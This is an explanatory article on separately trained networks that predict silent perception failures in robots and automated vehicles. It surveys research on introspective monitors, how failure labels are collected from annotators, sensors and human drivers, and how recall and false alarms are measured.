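# Separate networks that predict perception failures in robots and vehicles

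## Silent perception failures and the monitors that predict them

A failure monitor for robot perception is a separately trained model that runs alongside a perception system and continually estimates whether that system is failing. It outputs a failure score and raises an alarm when the score passes a chosen threshold. The robot or vehicle can then slow down, stop, switch to another sensor or hand control to a person. Engineers build these monitors because most modern perception systems are deep neural networks, which can give wrong results that look just like right ones.

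### How a missed pedestrian goes unannounced

*Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems*, a survey by Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman, divides an automated vehicle into sensing, perception and control. Cameras and lidar (a laser scanner that returns a 3D point cloud) collect raw data. Perception turns the data into a description of the scene. For instance, an object detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a category, a position and a confidence score, while a depth estimator outputs a distance for every pixel. The planner, which is part of the control stage, uses this description to choose a path and normally has no access to the raw data.

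Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van. The detector computes candidate boxes, scores each one and discards those below a cut-off. If no box around the pedestrian clears the cut-off, the planner receives a list of the van, two cars and a cyclist, the same list it would receive if the pedestrian were not there. Nothing in the list indicates that an object may be missing, so the vehicle keeps its speed.

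This is a silent failure, a wrong or missing output that comes with no warning to the rest of the system. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) uses much the same example and adds that the detector may otherwise seem to be working well. Depth estimators can also fail silently. One may give a glass door the distance of the wall behind it, with nothing to distinguish that value from the correct ones around it.

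A regulator can investigate a missing warning as a safety defect in its own right. In October 2024 NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into FSD, Tesla's driver-assistance software. The alleged defect is that FSD's "degradation detection system" does not detect a degraded state in poor visibility and so does not warn the driver properly. The file lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, and covers an estimated 2.4 million vehicles. In a letter dated July 2, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked Tesla for more information and said it had upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. The letter still uses the term "potential failure", so the defect remains an allegation.

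### Why low confidence is a poor warning

Distrusting a detector when its confidence scores are low can fail to catch missed objects, because a missed object may produce no candidate detection and therefore no score.

Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati ran CenterPoint, a lidar detector, on 6,019 frames from the nuScenes driving dataset. They counted a frame as a failure if any road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide ahead of the car had no matching detection within 3 metres, which gave 918 failures. Their simplest baseline used the highest confidence score in each frame, with lower confidence giving a higher failure score. They evaluated it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher failure score than a randomly chosen success. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

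The baseline reached 0.436, which is worse than chance. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest that this is because frames with a miss tend to contain more objects. A crowded street gives the detector more chances to find one easy object and score it highly, but also more chances to miss somebody. The highest score in a frame is a crude summary of confidence, and a subtler one might do better, but it would still be based only on the boxes the detector produced.

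### Drift in place of lost tracking

Silent failure also affects the systems that estimate a robot's position. Visual SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping) builds a map from camera images while tracking the camera's path through it. ORB-SLAM2, a widely used older system, matches hand-designed image features from frame to frame and loses tracking when too few of them match. This failure is loud, so the robot can try to find its position again or fall back on another sensor.

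*Failure or Drift?* (Thomas, Agnihotri and Keuper, August 2026) compared ORB-SLAM2 with two learned trackers, DPVO and DROID-SLAM. The test used 115 corrupted versions of one driving route from the KITTI benchmark, with noise, blur, fog, rain, low light and other effects. ORB-SLAM2 returned a usable trajectory in 62 of 101 recorded attempts. The learned trackers returned one every time, but their error was often above 100 metres under the more realistic corruptions, such as simulated fog and rain. The paper concludes that learned trackers largely replace outright loss of tracking with sustained drift. Because the drifting position is smooth and continuous, a planner that receives it has no sign that it is wrong.

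The study's corruption results come from one route, with one run per condition. The corruptions cannot explain all of the learned trackers' drift, because their median errors were already 64.9 and 82.0 metres across eleven uncorrupted KITTI routes. ORB-SLAM2 had a median error of 8.2 metres on those routes, but on one of them it returned a trajectory that was off by 518 metres. The older system can therefore also fail silently, though it does so less consistently.

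*Why does Deep Learning Improve Visual SLAM?* (2026) describes recordings in which two missing camera frames left a gap of a tenth of a second. Every version of ORB-SLAM3, the successor system, entered a "tracking lost" state. The learned systems carried on as if the camera had kept its previous velocity, with no image data to correct the guess, which partly explains how they can fail silently.

*Confidently Lost* (Rajule, Neelamagam and Bera, 2026) describes a test of MASt3R-SLAM, a learned mapping system, on a dark indoor recording. The system processed 1,605 frames, kept only 7 of them for its map, and reported no error. As an internal check, it uses one network to predict the geometry of the scene from two views, and accepts a match between the views if the two predictions are within 10 centimetres of each other. The predictions agreed more in the dark than they do in good light, yet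 over 95% of the accepted matches were wrong. Two frames of pure noise gave an agreement of 0.936, almost the same as the 0.935 for a real pair of dark frames.

The check passed because both predictions came from the same network and went wrong together. Rajule and colleagues suggest treating suspiciously high agreement as the alarm instead. A threshold of 0.65 flagged 9 of 11 failed runs and none of 55 working ones. However, they chose the threshold on those same runs, and it would have given a false alarm on a healthy walk by a legged robot.

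### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Run-time monitors try to answer one of three questions:

- Is the output uncertain?
- Is the input unlike the training data?
- Will this system fail on this input?

Only the last is failure prediction, and its answer can differ from both of the others.

Uncertainty is a property of the output. A detector may correctly identify a pedestrian with a score of only 0.5, and it may miss another pedestrian without producing any score. Unfamiliarity describes how an input relates to the training set (researchers call unfamiliar inputs "out-of-distribution"), and it does not determine whether the system will fail. A snow-covered street may be new to a detector trained in California, but every pedestrian may still stand out against the white. Detectors also miss pedestrians half hidden by parked cars, even though such pedestrians are common in city driving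 data.

A failure predictor learns from examples of one particular system's successes and failures. Each example has a failure label, which records whether the system failed on that input. The predictor is therefore specific to that system, and updating the system may make some of the old labels wrong. The predictor also has to generalise from past failures to new ones. An unfamiliar input can make it fail, just as it can the monitored system, which is one reason the question about training data still matters to people who want failure prediction.

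### From mine robots to predicting failure from an image

Roboticists have discussed these problems under the name "introspection" since Morris's (2007) doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, *Robotic Introspection for Exploration and Mapping of Subterranean Environments*. Morris worked with robots that explored mines and tunnels, some flooded or full of smoke, where hardware breaks and software assumptions stop holding. Morris argued that a robot should assess itself as well as its surroundings. According to *Crossing Boundaries*, a later paper on self-adjusting robots, Morris's system combined observations from perception and other parts of the robot's architecture into a single signature of the robot's state.

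A group at Oxford narrowed the idea to classifiers. *Knowing When We Don't Know*, by Grimmett, Paul and colleagues, introduced the term "introspective capacity", and *Introspective Classification for Robot Perception*, by Grimmett, Triebel and colleagues, developed it at length. The group calls a classifier introspective if it is highly uncertain whenever it makes a mistake.

Their stop-or-go example explains why this matters. Let *p* be the classifier's probability that something is in the robot's way. The expected cost of going is *p* times the cost of a collision, and the expected cost of stopping is (1 − *p*) times the cost of a needless stop. The robot takes the cheaper action, so it stops whenever

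*p* > (cost of a needless stop) / (cost of a needless stop + cost of a collision).

If a collision is 99 times as bad as a needless stop, the robot stops whenever *p* is above 1%. When a pedestrian is in the road, a classifier that outputs 0.3 is wrong, since it rates "clear" as more likely, but the robot still stops. If the classifier outputs 0.001, the robot keeps going and crashes. A metric that only counts right and wrong labels treats these two errors as equal.

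Grimmett and colleagues favour classifiers that average over many models consistent with the training data, rather than picking the single best one, because this gives more realistic uncertainty. Those models disagree on inputs far from the training data, which moves their average prediction towards 0.5. The uncertainty therefore partly reflects how unfamiliar the input is. In *Driven Learning for Driving*, Triebel, Grimmett and colleagues used this uncertainty to choose which data a person should label. In all this work, the same model produces both the classification and the uncertainty estimate.

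In *Predicting Failures of Vision Systems* (2014), Zhang, Wang and colleagues presented ALERT, which is separate from the vision system it monitors. It predicts how accurate that system will be on an image from the image alone, without running the system. For training, they ran the vision system on a set of images and recorded its accuracy on each. They then trained a support vector machine, a standard learning method of the time, to predict that accuracy from 14 generic image features such as colour and texture. ALERT flagged pictures from a ground robot that had strong shadows or bad exposure.

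When the vision system had its own confidence measure, that measure often predicted failure better than ALERT did. Combining the two predicted failure better than either did alone, so ALERT's image features carried some information that the system's own confidence lacked.

Zhang and colleagues also addressed an objection to all monitors of this kind, which is that a model able to predict a system's failures could be used to improve the system instead. Part of their reply was that detecting a wrong answer is easier than finding the right one. Knowing that a segmentation of an image is bad gives little information about which of the enormous number of other segmentations is correct. They also pointed out that ordinary training rewards correct labels and does nothing to tie confidence to the chance of being wrong.

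Another reply was that ALERT used features of the whole image, while the vision system worked on small patches. This reply is less convincing now, because a modern neural detector can already draw on most of the image. One of the systems ALERT monitored predicted how memorable a picture is and shared many features with ALERT, and ALERT helped it less than the others. The tasks differed in other ways too, but this result hints that a monitor benefits from having something the monitored system lacks.

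Neural networks soon replaced the hand-made features. An early example is *Introspective Perception* (Daftry, Zeng and colleagues, 2016), which studied a drone flying through forest.

### What "introspection" means now

The term "introspection" has since spread to designs that have little in common. *Did You Miss the Sign?* (2019), on traffic-sign detectors, sorted earlier work into methods that examine a vision system's output and separate systems that examine its input. The survey by Yatbaz and colleagues applies the term to monitors that use the raw sensor data, the perception system's intermediate results, its final output, or a mixture of these. TRIM, from two of the same researchers, reads the detector's activations, the numbers a neural network computes between its input and its output.

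Both ALERT and TRIM are therefore "introspective", although ALERT takes only the image as input and TRIM reads only the detector's internal activations. This difference matters a lot for catching silent failures. If the detector's early layers have already discarded the information about a pedestrian, the later activations may contain no trace of the person for a monitor to detect. An external monitor has its own weights and does not read the monitored system's activations, so it at least starts from the original sensor data.

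### Recall, false alarms and independence

Two rates describe how well a monitor works at a given threshold. Recall is the share of failures that trigger an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of failure-free inputs that trigger one. Suppose a detector fails on 100 of 1,000 frames, and the monitor raises an alarm on 80 of those 100 and on 90 of the 900 good frames. The monitor's recall is 80%, its miss rate is the remaining 20%, and its false-alarm rate is 10%. More than half of its 170 alarms are still false, because good frames are much more common than bad ones. A lower threshold catches more failures but also causes more false alarms.

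Neither rate shows why the 20 failures were missed, and the reason matters a great deal for safety. Two events are statistically independent if learning that one has happened doesn't change the probability of the other. If two components each fail on one input in 100 and their failures are independent, both fail on one input in 10,000. If they always fail on the same inputs, both fail on one in 100, and the second component provides no extra protection.

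A pedestrian in dark clothes on an unlit road may leave so little trace in a camera image that the detector outputs no box. A monitor with its own weights, training data and architecture may also miss the pedestrian and score the scene as an ordinary empty road, because it receives the same nearly black image. The central question about these monitors is how far separate data or a separate architecture makes their errors independent of the errors they are meant to catch.

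## Defining a failure and collecting labelled examples

A monitor learns to predict whatever its training labels mark as a failure. If they mark a frame as a failure whenever the detector misses any car, the monitor will raise alarms even when the only car likely to be missed is parked on the far side of a junction. If the labels leave out some real failures, the monitor learns to treat similar inputs as safe.

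Engineers label a frame by comparing the monitored system's output with a reference. The reference may be a person's annotation, data from a better sensor, the robot's own later estimates, a second camera view or the actions of a human driver. All of these are sometimes wrong, and the effect on the label depends on whether the monitored system is wrong too.

| | Reference is right | Reference is wrong |
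|---|---|---|
| **Monitored system is right** | "Success", correctly | "Failure", wrongly |
| **Monitored system is wrong** | "Failure", correctly | "Success", wrongly, if both make the same error; otherwise "failure" |

Suppose a detector fails on 100 of 1,000 frames, and the reference makes the same error on 20 of them. The labels then contain only 80 failures. A monitor that reproduces the labels perfectly will catch 80% of the real failures, but if the test labels come from the same reference, its measured recall will be 100%. If the monitor did flag one of the other 20 failures, the test would count it as a false alarm. Errors shared by the detector and the reference can therefore weaken a monitor through its labels, even if the monitor shares no weights or architecture with the detector.

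### Any missed object, or only those in the path

In human annotation, people draw a box around each object in a recorded image, and a program checks which of those objects the detector found. Someone still has to decide which missed objects make the frame a failure.

The share of frames labelled as failures depends on which misses count. On a street with 20 road users, two of them in the car's path, a detector might miss each one with a probability of 3%. If the misses are independent, the chance of at least one miss in the frame is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%, while the chance of at least one in the path is 1 − 0.97², or about 6%. Real misses cluster in difficult scenes, so the actual shares will differ. TRIM's rule, which counts only road users in a corridor ahead of the car, labelled 15% of its frames as failures.

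If every missed object counts as a failure, the monitor mostly learns to recognise crowded streets, and it raises an alarm on nearly half of all frames, too often to be of much use to a planner. Counting only missed objects in the vehicle's path relates the alarm more closely to danger, but it leaves fewer failures to learn from. It also excludes an undetected child on the pavement who is about to run into the road.

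*Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) proposes judging a failure by the risk it creates for the driving task. Its method takes the failures that a separate module has identified, generates other scenes that could plausibly be the real one, each with a probability, and estimates the risk from those scenes. The real scene must be among them, which is hard to guarantee when the failure is silent.

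Smaller details of the rule matter too. The KITTI driving benchmark ignores objects less than 25 pixels high, so a detector can miss a distant car without penalty. KITTI also requires a detected car's box to overlap the annotated box by more than 70%. A detector that finds the car but draws a loose box around it counts as missing it under this rule, though not under a 50% rule.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Introspective False Negative Prediction for Black-Box Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, trained a monitor to predict where a detector has missed objects. Kuhn's doctoral dissertation, *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems* (2022), reports that the monitor's precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall were both over 81% on KITTI. Both figures are based only on misses that can be identified from KITTI's annotations.

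If an annotator works from the same dark image as the detector, both may overlook the same pedestrian. The pedestrian then has no annotated box, so the frame counts as a success even though the detector missed them. Annotators can reduce such errors by checking the lidar data or watching the whole video, in which the pedestrian may later walk under a street lamp.

### A depth sensor that the robot carries only in training

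Annotation is slow and covers only the places that somebody has paid to have annotated. *IVOA* ("introspective vision for obstacle avoidance"; Rabiee and Biswas, 2019) replaces the annotator with a depth sensor. Only one robot needs the expensive sensor, and a monitor trained on its recordings can then be copied to cheaper robots that have only cameras.

The main system monitored was JPP, which finds obstacles with a pair of cameras. JPP computes where a given point in space would appear in each image. If the images look alike at those two locations, it registers an object at that point.

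The paper's abstract describes the labels as disagreements between two plans, one made from vision and one from the depth sensor. The actual procedure compares the two sensors at individual points on the ground:

1. A program lays a grid of points on the ground in front of the robot.
2. For each point, JPP decides from the camera images whether the area within 10 centimetres is free of obstacles.
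3. The program makes the same decision with data from a Kinect, a depth camera that uses infrared light.
4. It then finds the point in the left camera's image, cuts out the patch around it and labels the patch.

A patch is a true negative if both sensors find the ground free, and a true positive if both find an obstacle. It is a false positive if only JPP reports an obstacle, and a false negative if only the Kinect does. False negatives are the silent failures that matter most for collisions.

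The monitor is a neural network with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, the same layout as AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. It takes a patch of 100 by 100 pixels from the left camera and outputs a probability for each of the four labels. With only one camera's image, it can't repeat JPP's matching, so it has to learn to recognise likely failures from the patch's appearance. In use, it moves across the image in steps of 20 pixels and builds a map of likely failures. It processes each patch 20 times, each time with a different random half of the units in two layers switched off. The spread of the 20 results indicates how uncertain the monitor is.

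Rabiee and Biswas drove a small wheeled robot for more than 1.4 kilometres, through several buildings and over wet and dry surfaces outdoors. They collected about 120,000 frames and 6 million patches, using separate drives for training and testing. The monitor's accuracy, averaged over the four labels, was about 90% across all patches. Skipping the 30% of patches with the least certain predictions raised it to over 96%. However, this skipped roughly the same share of each label, so the higher figure leaves out nearly a third of the missed obstacles.

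Even when the monitor failed to predict a failure, it still detected the obstacle. If JPP reports free ground but the monitor predicts that JPP has correctly detected an obstacle, a robot could treat the contradiction as an alarm.

The failures that the monitor predicted most confidently involved either reflections and glare or dark stripes along the bottom of walls. Rabiee and Biswas also trained a monitor for a second stereo system, ELAS. In one scene, both systems mistook a reflection on the floor for an obstacle, but only JPP missed a blank wall. Each monitor correctly predicted the behaviour of its own system, which suggests that it had learned more from its labels than which images are difficult in general.

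Sunlight interferes with the Kinect's infrared camera, so Rabiee and Biswas could collect outdoor data only when there was little sun. Their monitor therefore had no examples of strong outdoor glare to learn from, although glare was one of the main causes of failure they found. They name 3D lidar as the ideal sensor for collecting this data.

Errors that the Kinect shares with the cameras are harder to notice than missing data. Infrared light mostly passes through clear glass, so a Kinect may measure the wall behind a glass door, while the stereo cameras match the texture of the same wall. Both then report free ground, and the door enters the training set as an example of safe floor. The choice of reference sensor affects how often this happens. Daftry and colleagues labelled their drone's images by the share of flight paths that its vision system judged correctly, using a stereo camera's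 results as the truth. A stereo camera also needs light, so it can fail in a dark forest along with the system it checks.

### A general theory of labels from consistency

*Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots* (Rabiee and Biswas, 2023) develops the idea behind IVOA into a general theory. It treats a perception system as a function that maps sensor readings to an estimate, such as a distance. The estimate equals the true value plus an error, and the probability of each size of error depends on the input. For instance, a stereo system may be accurate to a few centimetres on brick but off by metres on a blank wall. The monitor's task is to predict this error distribution from the sensor readings.

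Training it requires recorded errors, and the robot doesn't know the true values. The theory offers two substitutes. The first is consistency across sensors, which IVOA uses: the robot treats a better sensor's estimate as the truth. The assumption behind this becomes clear if we write out what the robot actually records:

recorded error = estimate − reference
= (estimate − truth) − (reference − truth).

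The robot records the difference between the sensor's error and the reference sensor's error. When the reference is nearly perfect, its error is close to zero and the label is good. But if a glass door is 2 metres away and both sensors report 5 metres, each is wrong by 3 metres and the recorded error is zero.

The reference can be an algorithm instead of another sensor. Rabiee and Biswas suggest that an algorithm too slow to run live could process the recorded images after the drive. It would have more computing time and more images to work with. But if it used the same cameras, it would still miss a pedestrian who left no trace in any of the images.

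The second substitute is consistency over time. A robot that builds a map keeps revising its estimates of earlier states as new data arrives. The theory assumes that these revised estimates are close to the truth. The robot uses its estimated motion to project them forward to the present, then compares the result with its current perception output.

Rabiee and Biswas applied this to the stereo version of ORB-SLAM, which matches features in each image to points on its map. For each match, they used the map and the estimated camera position to compute where the point should appear in the image, and took the distance from there to the matched feature as the error. They then interpolated between features to get an error value for most of the image, and trained a network to predict these values from the image alone.

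A system's estimates can be consistent with each other even after it has drifted, so they also used a statistical test to check whether the estimated camera motion agreed with a lidar-based SLAM system. With this check, the labels are more trustworthy but no longer come purely from the cameras' own consistency. A robot without lidar could not use it. The lidar may also have some of the same problems as the cameras, since a long, smooth corridor gives both sensors few landmarks.

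The monitor's output does not raise an alarm in this design. It sets how far ORB-SLAM trusts each feature. If *c* is the predicted error, scaled from 0 to 1, the feature gets a trust parameter of

θ = θ_max × (1 − *c*) / (1 + *c*).

A feature with no predicted error gets θ_max, and one with the maximum predicted error gets a θ of zero. A lower θ reduces how much large mismatches affect the estimated camera position.

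Rabiee and Biswas tested the combined system on two public benchmarks, in a simulator and on over 7 kilometres of driving on a university campus. The position error below is measured over short stretches, relative to the distance travelled.

| Test | Position error, ORB-SLAM | Position error, with monitor | Distance between tracking failures, ORB-SLAM | Distance between tracking failures, with monitor |
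|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campus robot | 9.20% | 5.85% | 357 m | 621 m |
| Simulator | 18.20% | 12.25% | 313 m | 450 m |
| EuRoC (drone) | 5.64% | 4.74% | one failure | one failure |
| KITTI (car) | 0.77% | 0.77% | no failures | no failures |

On KITTI, ORB-SLAM already worked well and the monitor made no real difference. The gains came from scenes with glare, reflections and moving shadows. On the campus, a lidar system supplied the reference positions for both training and testing, so its errors could have affected both the labels and the results. In the simulator, where the true positions are known exactly, the monitor still cut the position error by a third, so errors in the reference are unlikely to explain the improvement.

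On two simulated drives with fast turns, the monitor caused more tracking failures. It rejected unreliable features on the road surface, and the system found too few new ones during the turns to replace them. Plain ORB-SLAM kept tracking on those drives, but with large errors. The extra failures may be safer than large errors, because lost tracking does not go unnoticed.

The same paper tested a monitor for GA-Net, a neural network that estimates depth from two camera images. It counted any pixel with a depth error of more than 1 metre as a failure. This definition is crude because a 1-metre error is harmless for a building 60 metres away but dangerous for a wall 2 metres away. The experiment ran in a simulator, which supplies exact depths, so it did not test how wrong labels would affect the monitor.

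Rabiee and Biswas compared the monitor with an ensemble of three separately trained copies of GA-Net, in which disagreement between the copies signals a likely failure. The published recall was 0.87 for the monitor and 0.85 for the ensemble. These figures appear to be averages of the recall on failures and the recall on successes, because another method in the comparison flagged almost no failures and still has a published recall of 0.50. Flagging nothing would give a recall of 0 on failures and 1 on successes. If so, the monitor caught at least 74% of the failures. In a simulated neighbourhood that neither GA-Net nor the monitor was trained on, the monitor's published recall fell to 0.82, which would mean it caught at least 63%.

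The ensemble had a higher F1 score, which combines precision and recall (0.72 against the monitor's 0.69). The monitor's main advantage was speed, at 17 milliseconds per input compared with 245 for the ensemble.

### Disagreement over time or between two cameras

A detector's own inconsistencies can also reveal its errors. Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues (2017), in *Failing to Learn*, looked for missed cars by comparing a detector's results on pairs of similar images. They used two kinds of comparison:

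- **Over time.** A tracker follows each detected car from frame to frame. If the tracker expects a car at a certain place and the detector reports none there, the detector may have missed it.
- **Between two cameras.** The detector runs on both images of a stereo pair. A program shifts each box from the right image to where it should appear in the left one. If the detector reports nothing there, it may have missed the car in the left image.

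Many of these disagreements are not real misses. The tracker may have drifted onto the background, or the car may be hidden from one camera. Ramanagopal and colleagues therefore trained a random forest as a second-stage classifier to separate real misses from other disagreements. It uses about a dozen features, such as the size and position of the suspected car and its overlap with nearby detections. Its training labels came from a video game, where the position of every car is known.

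The results are given as average precision, which averages precision over different levels of recall. With the weakest of three detectors, treating every disagreement over time as a miss scored only 0.44 on the game data, and the classifier raised this to 0.77. With the strongest detector, on real KITTI recordings, the scores were 0.87 without the classifier and 0.94 with it. The raw disagreements are thus much better labels when the detector is already good.

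The two comparisons mostly flagged different errors. With the strongest detector on KITTI, the comparison over time predicted 1,335 misses and the stereo comparison predicted 1,509, but only 493 were predicted by both. Ramanagopal and colleagues take this as a sign that the two complement each other. A monitor trained on labels from only one comparison would also learn to treat many of the misses flagged by the other as successes.

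The paper acknowledges that neither method can flag an object that the detector never detects. If the detector misses a pedestrian in dark clothes in every frame from both cameras, its results are consistent and every frame counts as a success. MASt3R-SLAM passed its internal check in the dark because of the same weakness. Here the reference is the same detector applied to an almost identical image, so shared errors are especially likely. The methods are good at finding flickering detections, but they leave the most persistent failures out of the training set.

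Late detection is a related problem. Ramanagopal and colleagues give the example of a car that pulls out of a driveway and goes undetected for 10 frames. A forward tracker has nothing to follow until the first detection, so checking for disagreement over time misses those 10 frames, which are the most urgent. A program that labels recordings after the drive could avoid this by also tracking backwards from the first detection.

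### Human drivers as the reference

The last kind of reference is a human driver. Kuhn distinguishes a component-level failure, such as a misclassified object, from a system-level failure, in which a person has to take control. Labels from human driving describe the system as a whole, so a monitor trained on them also learns to predict errors in planning and control.

In *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018) labelled failures using human driving, without any takeovers. They trained a network to predict a driver's steering angle and speed from front-camera video and the car's recent motion. A moment counted as a failure if the predicted steering angle or speed differed from the driver's by at least a set threshold. The monitor, a second network of the same design, learned to predict whether such a failure would occur within the next two seconds.

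About 150,000 recorded sequences from Switzerland were split into three equal parts, one for training the driving network, one for training the monitor and one for testing. The monitor needed separate data because the driving network makes unusually few errors on data it was trained on.

Hecker and colleagues then tried three definitions of failure with the same driving network. They let the monitor hand the riskiest 25% of driving to a human and compared the result with handing over at regular intervals. By the paper's measure, the gain in safety depended heavily on the definition:

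| A failure is a difference of at least | Safety gain |
|---|---|
| 5° or 2 km/h | 19% |
| 7° or 3 km/h | 65% |
| 10° or 5 km/h | 154% |

The strictest definition may pick up noise in the recorded steering and speed, which no monitor can predict. Comparing two published monitors therefore requires comparing their definitions of failure first.

Many of the failures occurred at junctions, partly because the driving network had no information about the route. If it steered left and the driver turned right, that counted as a failure, even if both turns were safe. The opposite error, labelling a failure as safe, is more dangerous. It can happen when a driver fails to notice a cyclist and the network also keeps going, because their actions match.

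In *Introspective Black Box Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues (2020) used three months of data from BMW research vehicles. Their labels were real disengagements, the moments when automated driving ended and a person took over. They trained an LSTM, a network that processes sequences, on up to ten seconds of data before each disengagement. Its inputs were measurements of the car's state and the number of objects the car had detected. It predicted disengagements up to seven seconds ahead with more than 80% accuracy.

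This monitor treats the car as a black box, but the object count comes from the perception system. If the detector misses three pedestrians, the monitor receives a count that is three too low.

The same group then added other inputs. *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion* (2022) averaged the failure probabilities from a model of camera images and a model of the car's state. The averaged prediction was over 85% accurate seven seconds ahead, with a false-positive rate of 20%. *Trajectory-Based Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* used the car's planned paths, with more than 2,600 disengagements from over six months of test drives. Kuhn's dissertation combined all three inputs. The combination predicted over 86% of failures seven seconds ahead, with a false-positive rate below 15%.

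Drivers would still find those rates hard to tolerate. An hour of uneventful driving contains 360 ten-second stretches. If the monitor judged each one separately and raised an alarm for 15% of them, the driver would get 54 false alarms an hour.

A takeover is also an unreliable sign of a silent failure. In the BMW data, either the car or the driver could start a disengagement. When the car starts one, it has already detected a problem, so the failure isn't silent. A cautious driver may take over when the car was about to brake anyway, which produces a false failure label. If the detector misses a pedestrian who stays on the pavement, the driver has no reason to act, so the miss goes unrecorded. The time of a takeover also doesn't show when the failure began. Kuhn points out that a system that crashes was probably driving unsafely beforehand.

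One strength of takeovers as labels is that an attentive driver sees the road differently from the detector and has different experience, so many of the detector's errors will be obvious to the driver. *AI recognizes potentially critical traffic situations seven seconds in advance*, a 2021 press release from the Technical University of Munich, reports that researchers there analysed around 2,500 interventions and that their monitor can only predict situations of a kind it has seen before.

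However, drivers and cameras can fail in the same conditions, such as low sun, heavy rain or an unlit road. Kuhn notes that test vehicles have had accidents even with safety drivers on board. If neither the driver nor the detector notices a pedestrian at night and the car passes half a metre away, the driver doesn't take over, and the recording goes into the training set as an example of successful driving.

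## Predicting failure from the sensor data alone

The BMW monitor inherited the detector's errors through the object count. An input-only monitor, such as ALERT, avoids this because it receives only the raw sensor data. At run time, it shares nothing with the monitored system except the sensor.

The main argument for this design is that recognising a difficult input can be easier than giving the right answer for it. For example, anyone can see that a photograph of a road is nearly black, even if nobody can tell whether there is a pedestrian in it. Daftry and colleagues point to a precedent in biometrics, where researchers rate the quality of a fingerprint scan to predict how well the matching software will do on it.

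Engineers can train an input-only monitor for any perception system, because they only need a set of inputs and a record of how well the system did on each. The monitor can also run before the perception system, so the robot can reject a bad image without processing it further. A check based on confidence has to suit the particular system and can only run after it.

The disadvantage is that an input-only monitor can't detect even obvious errors in the output. If a software fault makes a detector return an empty list on a clear, crowded street, the input gives the monitor no basis for raising an alarm.

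### The forest drone

Daftry and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University presented their monitor at the IROS robotics conference in October 2016. The drone's forward camera sent images to a base station, which estimated depth by tracking how the image changed as the drone moved. A planner then compared 78 possible 5-metre flight paths and chose one that avoided the obstacles in the depth map. The depth estimator used geometry and needed no training, so the monitor shared neither training data nor architecture with it.

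The training target for an image was the fraction of the 78 paths on which the single-camera depth map agreed with the stereo reference about whether the path was blocked. This ties the target to the drone's task, since a depth error matters only if it changes which paths look safe. But if the single camera misses a thin tree that blocks 6 of the paths and gets the other 72 right, the target is 72/78, or 92%, which looks good even though the drone may choose one of the 6. The target also gives a missed tree and an imaginary one the same weight.

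The monitor has two networks, each with the same basic layout as AlexNet. One takes a single video frame, and the other takes optical flow, which describes how far each part of the image has moved between consecutive frames. Optical flow lets the monitor detect problems such as a sudden rotation. Another layer combines the networks' outputs into one list of features. A linear support vector machine then turns these features into a failure score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for less reliable images.

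Daftry and colleagues first trained the image network's convolutional layers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the flow network on almost 20,000 videos of human actions. They then used 60,000 forest images taken at several locations in summer and winter, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for validation. They kept continuous sequences together when splitting the data. Neighbouring video frames are almost identical, so a random split would have put near-copies of training images in the validation set. They do not say whether the two sets came from different parts of the forest.

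### The error-versus-failure-rate curve

Daftry and colleagues evaluated the monitor with the error-versus-failure-rate curve, a measure from the ALERT paper. To produce the curve, they sorted the test images by predicted reliability and calculated the mean depth error on the most reliable share of them, for every share from 0 to 1.

Suppose a depth estimator is off by 1 metre on eight images and by 6 metres on two others. The mean error over all ten is 2 metres. If the monitor ranks the two bad images last, discarding the bottom 20% reduces the mean error to 1 metre. If only one of the bad images is in the bottom 20%, the mean error falls to about 1.6 metres. A random ranking leaves it at 2 metres on average.

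The name of the curve is confusing because the paper defines the failure rate as the share of images on which the system gives no output, but then describes plotting the share of images it keeps. Only the share kept fits the paper's description of a good curve, in which the error starts low and rises as the rate approaches 1.

Daftry and colleagues compared the monitor with the depth estimator's own uncertainty, measured as the variance of its depth estimates averaged over all pixels. The monitor ranked the images better than this variance did. The researchers repeated the experiment with two other depth estimators, a neural network and a non-linear regression method. For the regression method, which had a high mean error, the variance was little better than chance, while the monitor still worked well.

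These results measure only how well the monitor ranks images. A robot also needs a threshold for raising an alarm, and the curve does not show how many failures the monitor catches at any given threshold. Daftry and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 in flight but did not report its recall or false-alarm rate.

### About 1,000 metres between interventions

When the score passed 0.5, the drone stopped following its planned path and made emergency manoeuvres for three seconds. It moved in straight lines in different directions, without rotating, to give the camera a better view. It resumed normal planning once the predicted reliability improved.

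Daftry and colleagues flew the drone at 1.5 metres per second on a light tether, which US regulations required. They measured how far it flew before the pilot had to step in to prevent a crash. With the monitor, the drone flew about 1,000 metres on average, or roughly 11 minutes, which was significantly farther than without the monitor. The difference was larger where the trees were denser.

The trials show that the monitor and the manoeuvres together helped, but not how much each contributed. A single camera can measure depth only if it changes position, and turning on the spot gives it almost no depth information. Moving sideways for three seconds therefore improves the depth map whether or not the alarm was correct. A drone that made the same manoeuvres at random times would have been a useful comparison.

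The flights also had no reference depth, so nobody could check which alarms were correct. Many came during overexposure and fast rotation, both known problems for this depth estimator. The monitor also raised alarms over open ground, which it had not seen in training, so those alarms may have been reactions to an unfamiliar scene rather than to depth errors.

### Is the monitor "orthogonal" to the system's own beliefs?

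Daftry and colleagues concluded that their monitor "captures information orthogonal to the underlying perception system's beliefs". Their experiments do not show that the monitor's information has no overlap with the system's own confidence, which is what "orthogonal" literally means here.

Suppose the depth estimator fails on 100 images, and the variance flags 50 of them while the monitor flags 80. If the monitor's 80 include all 50 flagged by the variance, the variance adds nothing, and both miss the same 20 failures. If their misses are independent, both miss only 10 failures, which is 20% of the 50 that the variance misses. The monitor catches more failures than the variance in either case, so that result does not show how much the two overlap.

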